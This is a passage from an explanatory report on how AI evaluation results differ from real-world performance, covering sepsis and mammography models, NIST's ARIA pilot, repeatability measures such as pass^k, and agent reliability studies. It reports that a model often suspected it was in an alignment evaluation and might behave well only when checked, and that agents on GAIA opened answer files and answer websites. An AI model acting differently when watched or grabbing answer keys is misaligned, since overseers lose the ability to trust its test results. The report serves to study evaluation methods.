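This result partly reflects how the tasks were selected, however. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once models can do them, the remaining ones will always make models look unready. The work also comes from a single research organisation with demanding standards. Still, Hong, Burnham and Bye give a plausible general reason for the gap, which is that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade. The models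 Epoch tested did better on clearly defined work such as coding and worse wherever the job required judgement.

### Two medical systems in use

Epic Systems sells hospital records software, and many US hospitals used its model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

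Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

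Some of the difference may come from disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, not only from the change of hospital. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the hospitals that relied on Epic's figures could not see the problem until someone compared the alerts with patients' outcomes.

The same model also illustrates drift, a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how its inputs relate to the right answer. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals postponed routine operations and filled with a new kind of patient. Wong and colleagues compared the model's alerts in 24 US hospitals before and after this change. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, although nobody had changed the model. Alert counts alone can't show how much accuracy fell, because severe Covid can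 itself cause sepsis, but they do show that staff were suddenly seeing alerts for a much larger share of their patients.

Tools change more abruptly, as when the flight database starts returning its fields in a new order. Tests often exclude such problems from their results. In the Oxford experiment, a technical fault stopped some of the models from answering in time, and Bean and colleagues replaced the 98 participants affected. Replacing them was sensible in an experiment about medical advice, but a clinic that deployed the same service would have to count those conversations as failures.

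AI systems do not always perform worse in use than in testing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists could read each set of images with or without an AI system. The system marked images it classified as normal and prompted radiologists to look again if they passed images it classified as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women for further examination when they used it.

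*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022), an earlier test on stored images, reported less impressive results. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. In a simulation where it handled only the cases it classified with high confidence and left the rest to a radiologist, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone. The two studies used different measures, and the German radiologists chose when to use the system, so Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for that statistically. Even so, the benefit clearly persisted in practice and may well have been larger there.

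This is almost the reverse of the Oxford result, in which strong models did not help the people using them. Three differences probably explain the contrast. Mammograms come from standard machines, so the software doesn't depend on a patient's choice of words. Its users are specialists who can judge its suggestions, and it interrupts them only when a second look might help.

### Models that recognise a test

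A test may also be unrepresentative because the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to break a rule.

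A model that suspects it is being tested has no obvious reason to answer a chemistry question differently, so this suspicion probably matters little for ordinary accuracy. It matters more for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, because a model might behave well only when it suspects that someone is checking. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

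The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test. It does not show that the model believed this, behaved differently because of it, or would behave badly in use. Whether the test results carry over to real work depends largely on how often the model has the same thought there. If it has the thought in 90% of real jobs too, the two settings differ little in this respect, and the results may carry over reasonably well. If it has the thought in only 2% of real jobs, the testers have observed the model almost entirely while it was considering this possibility, which its users will rarely see.

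Looking only at the cases in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested does little to solve the problem, because only 40 of 1,000 test cases would be left, and they would probably be unusual. Testers can instead run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the model's behaviour, though this works only if the disguised version is convincing. The other option is to monitor agents in actual use. AISI considers such oversight increasingly important, but its testing indicates that several properties that make it possible are weakening.

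### Combining three kinds of test

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tries to narrow the gap by examining the same application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators send it prepared prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose and then fill in a questionnaire.

The pilot used three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning a trip. Annotators then assessed 508 of the resulting conversations. NIST (2025) combined their judgements with the testers' own impressions into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The report on the pilot gives one example for each task, each from a different application:

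| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores can be compared only within a row, because the applications and tasks differ. For trip planning and television, the prepared prompts made the application look safer than it was with ordinary users. For meal planning, they made it look less safe, possibly because few people planning dinner make such difficult requests. One prompt asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and another asked about a guest with coeliac disease and was followed by a suggestion to add cheese. A prepared test can therefore overstate or understate an application's safety, depending on whether its author made it easier or harder than normal use.

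In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results. This cautious choice keeps a good result in one kind of test from hiding a bad one in another. But the overall score can't be used to estimate what users will experience, since the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the prepared prompts.

Users and annotators also disagreed. In field testing, users gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, while the annotators' score was 3.56. Users were more critical of the television application than the annotators were. User satisfaction alone therefore cannot show whether a system is accurate or failing.

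Field testing is closer to use than a benchmark, but the participants were still following instructions to suppose that they wanted a recipe or a trip, and nobody had to eat the result. Nor does ARIA certify anything, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. (In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a broader framework called TEVV-Athlon for assessing the real-world outcomes of AI systems.)

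### Measuring deployed accuracy directly

Once a system is running, its owner can estimate its accuracy in use without guessing how users or cases differ from the test. The owner draws a random sample from the log of real cases, has qualified people work out the right answer to each, and counts how often the system was right. If it was right in 308 of 400 sampled cases, the estimate is 77%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on whether the system handled ten thousand cases or ten million.

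The sample has to be random. Reviewing only the cases that customers complain about takes less work, but a customer who receives too large a refund seldom complains. It can also help to sample unfamiliar cases more heavily, to get enough of them to judge, and then weight the results by how common each kind of case is. Ideally, the auditors should reach their own answer before seeing the system's, since a confident answer may sway them.

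All of this depends on having ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which to judge the system, and it is often missing. In the ARIA pilot, 741 judgements reached the question of whether the application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them (15%) the annotators could not tell, even though they had the whole conversation. Unresolved cases make an estimate much less certain than the usual margin of error suggests. If auditors can settle only 300 of 400 cases and the system was right in 231 of those 300, its accuracy is 77% on the settled cases, but on the whole sample it could be anywhere from 58%, if it was wrong in every unsettled case, to 83%, if it was right in all of them. Leaving out the unsettled cases amounts to assuming that they are like the others, although they are probably harder.

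A system's decisions can also make it impossible to check whether its predictions were right. When a bank's system rejects a loan application, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the useful alert is then recorded as a false alarm. A bank can approve a small random share of the applications its system would reject and see whether those applicants repay, but a hospital can't ethically withhold antibiotics to test its alerts.

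Owners who lack ground truth tend to use substitutes, such as whether people accepted the output. An Epoch AI survey found that workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits, but Epoch cautioned that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality. The Oxford participants accepted many wrong suggestions. Using another AI model as the auditor is cheap and fast but has its own bias. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model that audits itself is likely to overstate its accuracy.

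In other cases the right answer becomes known only later. A loan may take years to go bad. A cancer that screening missed may not be found for months, which is why Eisemann and colleagues could count the cancers that radiologists found but could not yet say what share of all cancers that was. Judging a system on the results available so far is risky because early results are rarely typical. Loans that fail in the first month, for example, are more likely than later failures to involve fraud. It is safer to take all the cases from a given month and wait until nearly all of them have been resolved. For a loan system that could take several years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then.

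## Measuring reliability with repeated and disturbed runs

An audit of live cases shows how often a system was right, but each real case happens only once, so the audit can't show whether the system would be right again on the same case. To find out, testers have to give the system the same task several times. They can also disturb the conditions, for example by rewording the request or making a tool fail, and see how much the results change.

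### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of repeatability called pass^k. The benchmark tests an agent doing customer service for a simulated shop or airline. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and a language model plays the customer. The customer's request is the same in every run of a task, but its wording may vary. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

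pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It is easy to confuse with an older measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Both equal ordinary accuracy when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether failed attempts can be detected and discarded. A programmer with good automatic tests can have a model write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes, so pass@10 is a fair measure of how useful the model is. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and customers with the same request expect the same decision, so pass^k is the better measure.

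To estimate either measure, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k runs out of n, then

- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, if three out of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in three of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.30. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 0.36. This method overestimates pass^2 on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises its square by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

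The best model in the 2024 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. These scores are long out of date, but they show how to interpret the measure. If GPT-4o had solved the same 61% of tasks in every run, its pass^8 would also have been 61%. It would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance of solving each task in each run. The actual score was between the two, so GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

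The two agents discussed earlier are both 60% accurate, but one always solves the same six tasks in ten, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Always the same six in ten | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency for a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

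A pass^5 of 0.60 does not mean that the first agent has a 60% chance of getting through five different requests. If requests arrive at random, both agents have the same 8% chance of handling five in a row. Only the first agent's owner can improve on that, by sending the requests that always fail to a person. (The same multiplication makes long tasks hard, and it takes far more than five runs to show that failures are rare.)

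The two measures of repeatability can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a new version of an agent solves a task half the time, and the old version never solved it. Outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, while pass^5 rises from 0 to 0.03. Outcome consistency is useful for diagnosing erratic behaviour, but a developer who tried to maximise it alone would have a reason to reject the better version.

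### Scoring the four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness, predictability and safety, and they took all four dimensions from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a plain-language account by the same group, gives the example of reactor protection systems, which must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown. All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

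- Consistency = (outcome consistency + trajectory consistency + resource consistency) / 3
- Robustness = the average, over three kinds of disturbance, of disturbed accuracy / normal accuracy, with each ratio capped at 1
- Predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure
- Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)
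- Overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Trajectory consistency compares the steps an agent takes in different runs of the same task. It is the average of two scores, one for how similar the mix of actions is and one for how similar their order is. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, searches for flights, changes the booking and charges a card, and in the next run swaps the first two steps. The mix is identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in four steps, so the second score is 0.5 and trajectory consistency is 0.75.

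Resource consistency covers quantities such as cost, time and the number of calls. It equals e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. Five runs costing $1, $1, $1, $1 and $6 have a mean of $2 and a standard deviation of $2, so their cost consistency is about 0.37. Such an agent would be hard to budget for even if every run succeeded.

To measure predictability, the testers ask the agent after each task to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. The predictability score combines calibration and discrimination, which the testers also measure separately. To measure calibration, they group the tasks into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each band, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the probability that the agent reports higher confidence for a randomly chosen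 success than for a randomly chosen failure. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't discriminate, so its ratings don't help its owner decide which results to check.

To score safety, a language model reads the record of each task, lists the violations and rates their severity. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in a task counts. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96.

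These figures show why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in roughly one task out of sixteen, yet its safety score is higher than its scores for consistency and predictability, which are both 0.84. Including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90. They instead treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. The separate safety score is also an average, so an agent that deletes a database once in 100 otherwise clean tasks still gets 0.99, and a buyer should also ask for the list of violations.

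### The experiment and its corrections

The final version of the study, from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks five times each. The other 24 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

Where possible, the testers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this may overestimate reliability, since a model may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't offer the setting, so the testers ran them with their default settings. Their consistency scores may therefore be affected by some randomness that doesn't affect the other models' scores.

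The testers then disturbed the tasks in three ways. GPT-4o reworded each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Other runs changed the format of the data and tools, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and field names followed a different convention. In a third set of runs, tool calls failed at random with errors such as timeouts and server errors. None of these disturbances involves an attacker, and in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, the group told NIST that agents break under minor variations even without one.

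Some of these disturbances are milder than they sound. The testers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but the surrounding software retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time. Under the published pseudocode, the agent therefore receives an error on about 2% of its calls, and it would see no errors in roughly four in five tasks with ten calls. A rewording can even make a task easier. One example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version asks about Paris directly.

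Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains how the final version corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The preprint's formula divided an overestimate of the variance by the highest variance possible at the task's success rate, so any task whose five runs did not all agree scored 0, the same as a coin toss. Under the corrected formula, a task that an agent solved four times out of five scores 0.36.

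The corrected score still overstates an agent's consistency because five runs are a small sample. An agent with a true 60% chance of success on every task would score about 0.23 on average in a five-run test, not the 0.04 that its true success rate implies. Princeton University chose the formula to describe the observed runs, which is reasonable, but a buyer wants an estimate of the agent's behaviour in general. A buyer can easily calculate a more useful number from the score, which is the share of pairs of runs in which one succeeds and the other fails. With five runs, this share is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency), and the small number of runs does not bias it.

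The group also found that agents could get the GAIA answers. The answers were in a file the agents could open, and folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The final version closes these routes. It also adds a missing component for reading Excel files, without which agents had failed every task that involved one. Such a fault is a problem for a reliability study because an agent that fails in every run looks perfectly consistent.

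### What the runs showed

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The scores below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and its pages on single models, including *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

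| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
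| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

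The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Even Claude 3 Haiku, which failed four tasks in five, has an overall reliability of 0.70, so reliability has much less room to improve than accuracy. It is fairer to compare how much each measure's shortfall from a perfect score shrank. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the error rate fell by 48% and the distance from perfect reliability by about 40%, so reliability barely lagged, if at all. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA, where tasks are open-ended, the error rate fell by 56% but the distance from perfect reliability fell by only about a quarter, so the lag there seems real.

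Consistency depends heavily on the kind of work. Two GPT-5.5 runs of the same task, for example, disagreed about 11% of the time on τ-bench and 25% on GAIA. Its resource use typically varied by less than a fifth of the mean on τ-bench and about half on GAIA. Across the models, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

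Tool faults and format changes made little difference to most models, but faults rarely reached the agent, which makes this result less reassuring. Models differed more when requests were reworded, with Gemini 2.5 Flash keeping only 69% of its accuracy on GAIA. On τ-bench, the fixed set of tools probably limits how far an agent can go wrong after misreading a request, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start an entirely different web search.

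A model can have a robustness score near 1 and still be inaccurate or inconsistent. Claude 3 Haiku lost no accuracy when tasks were reworded, but its accuracy was already low. Because the score compares averages, it is also 1 when rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a discrimination score of 0.52, so its stated confidence was almost useless for picking out its failures. Its combined predictability score was still 0.82, because that score also rises with accuracy. If it had reported 80.8% confidence on every task, it would have scored slightly higher, at 0.845. GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.837 with a constant confidence level, barely below its actual 0.844. The discrimination score is therefore more useful than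 the combined score for judging whether an agent's stated confidence can identify the cases to send to a person.

Violations became much rarer on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks, GPT-5.5 in 6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 3%. On GAIA, hardly any model broke the rules, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring safety.

There is less evidence for models released after May 2026. The evaluation and data company Toloka compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 on identical tasks, with the same policies, tools and simulated user. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 had a lower pass rate and did worse over repeated runs. Toloka ran the models at different times and can't rule out hidden changes on OpenAI's side. The result is a good reason to repeat the tests after an upgrade, but a single company's private test doesn't show that newer models are generally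 less reliable.

### Guessing instead of declining

Another way to test whether a model recognises its limits is to ask it factual questions and let it decline. The AA-Omniscience test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guessed instead of declining on the questions it did not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of them. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

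These are all strong models, so capability doesn't determine how often a model guesses. The guessing rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 400 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. The first gives 177 wrong answers and the second gives 66, but the second also leaves 534 questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether someone is available to deal with the unanswered questions.

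The result can also depend on when the model has to judge itself. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 leads several rankings but has difficulty distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. In the Princeton study, the same model's discrimination was fairly good, at 0.72 on τ-bench and 0.76 on GAIA. The difference may be because the Princeton testers asked for its confidence after the task, when it could look back over everything it had done. An agent about to make an irreversible payment needs to judge its confidence before it acts.

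### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues concede that improvements in models might make separate measurements of reliability unnecessary, but only if a model reaches perfect accuracy. They think current models are far from that and that developers will keep building harder benchmarks.

Accuracy limits how erratic an agent can be. At 80% accuracy, true outcome consistency can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, and at 99% it must be at least 0.96. By this measure, the objection is nearly right for very accurate agents. But over enough repetitions, agents with the same accuracy can still differ widely. A 99% accurate agent has a pass^100 of 0.99 if it always fails the same 1% of tasks, but 0.37 if each attempt at any task has a 1% chance of failing.

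Perfect accuracy on a fixed test guarantees consistency on that test, but not robustness or safety. An agent that solves every task in a benchmark's original wording could still fail when a customer words the request differently. It could also break rules and still pass, because τ-bench mainly checks the final state of the database. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still counts as successful.

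So far, the measurements don't suggest that accuracy can substitute for reliability either. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than an agent that solved 54.7% of the tasks, but its outcome consistency was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.76. The strongest models have improved a great deal since this study, but none of the six that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met Epoch's employee standard on any task. The reply from Rabanser and colleagues therefore still holds for work of that kind.

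### Weak points in the measurements

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produces the same ideas every time is not very useful, and an agent that tries different routes may cope better with an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out whatever doesn't suit their purpose. This answers the objection for someone choosing an agent for a particular job. But the published overall scores use only one of many possible sets of weights, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models shouldn't decide a purchase.

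The study's narrowness is a more serious problem, as the group concedes. Two benchmarks cover few of the jobs people give agents, and each τ-bench task makes up almost 4% of the score. GPT-5.5 came second of 15 on τ-bench and eighth on GAIA, so a third benchmark could easily produce another order. The testers also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps) per benchmark, though they plan to test widely used ones such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Until then, it is safest to treat the scores as describing only these set-ups. A company can apply the same method to its own agent and requests, which would be more informative than any published ranking.

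An AI judge, GPT-4o, decided which rules the agents had broken, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability is in question. If it wrongly flagged 3% of clean tasks, nearly half of GPT-5.5's recorded violations would be false. An error of that size would not explain the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's 64% and GPT-5.5's 6%, but it might change the order of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The severity weights are questionable too. The judge's instructions rate exposing personal data as high severity, 6 to 8 out of 10, but the conversion to weights treats scores from just above 5.5 up to 8 as medium. These problems affect only the safety scores, since the benchmarks' answer keys determine success and failure.

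Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures. An agent could achieve excellent calibration simply by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence, or become more consistent by giving up on every task it sometimes fails. The group stresses that these tests should complement human oversight, trials in an isolated environment and monitoring. These safeguards limit the harm from a misleading score but don't prevent one. The group's proposal for benchmarks that generate new tasks, with different field names, layouts and faults each time, is more helpful because there are no fixed answers to memorise. Publishing accuracy and pass^k alongside the other scores also helps, because an agent that gives up on difficult tasks to look consistent will do worse on accuracy and can't gain on pass^k.

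## How much evidence shows that failures are rare

Five runs of a task can reveal that an agent is erratic, but they are too few to show that it rarely fails, because an agent that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through all five without a failure. Showing that failures are as rare as one in 10,000 takes far more evidence, and for some jobs no practical amount of testing is enough.

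### Failure rates and exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened. If a refund agent makes four wrong payments in 2,000 hours of task work, its failure rate is 0.002 per hour. Its mean time between failures is the inverse, 500 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of getting through 500 hours without one is only e⁻¹, or about 37%, so a mean of 500 hours does not guarantee 500 hours without a failure.

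Pan and colleagues point out that people rarely record exposure for AI systems. Incident reports describe what went wrong but not how many tasks went right, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates and mean time between failures to the service status data that companies such as OpenAI publish. Such data can show how often a service goes down, but not how often it gives wrong answers while it is running.

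### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3 / n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If a single failure turns up along the way, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 47,000. (The bound is not an estimate. A system with 300 clean trials may turn out never to fail.)

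The trials have to be separate cases drawn from real use. Running 100 scenarios 300 times each also produces 30,000 runs but gives much weaker evidence. Suppose the system always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 1,000 real cases. There is a 90% chance that 100 randomly chosen scenarios include no such case. All 30,000 runs could then succeed even though the true failure rate is ten times the bound they seem to establish.

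The number of trials needed also depends on how many failures reviewers notice. If they miss one in three, an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate requires 45,000 trials with no observed failures, instead of 30,000.

### Small errors in long tasks

Errors add up over the steps of a long task, as they do over many cases in a day. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a system that gets 99% of steps right completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

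If the system repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r).

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Repairing nine in ten errors therefore helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. But the system has to detect an error before it can repair it. A failed software test is easy to detect, but a refund of the wrong amount looks much like a correct one. Using a second copy of the model as a checker may help less than expected, because agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the agents' failure rates as if their failures were independent.

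The calculation also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48 steps, and the shorter version was the first half of the longer one. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In later experiments, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, tested at 48 and 96 steps, showed a larger drop.

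If agents doing ordinary work behave in the same way, a step error rate measured on short tasks will underestimate how often long ones fail. Zhao's experiment used arithmetic, which is very different from work such as booking flights, so whether they do is still an open question. The experiment also suggests a remedy. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to about the short-task level. An owner could likewise split a long job into parts and check each result before starting the next part, provided that a person or program can tell whether the result is right.

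### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of how success falls with task length come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experienced professionals attempt each task, and the average time of the successful attempts usually sets the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

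S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β describes how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

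Horizons have grown so fast that METR's tasks can hardly measure them. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Measurement is weakest for long tasks because only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

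In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

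The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the growth trend hardly depends on them, but that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A buyer should therefore give little weight to the difference between a 10-hour and a 15-hour horizon.

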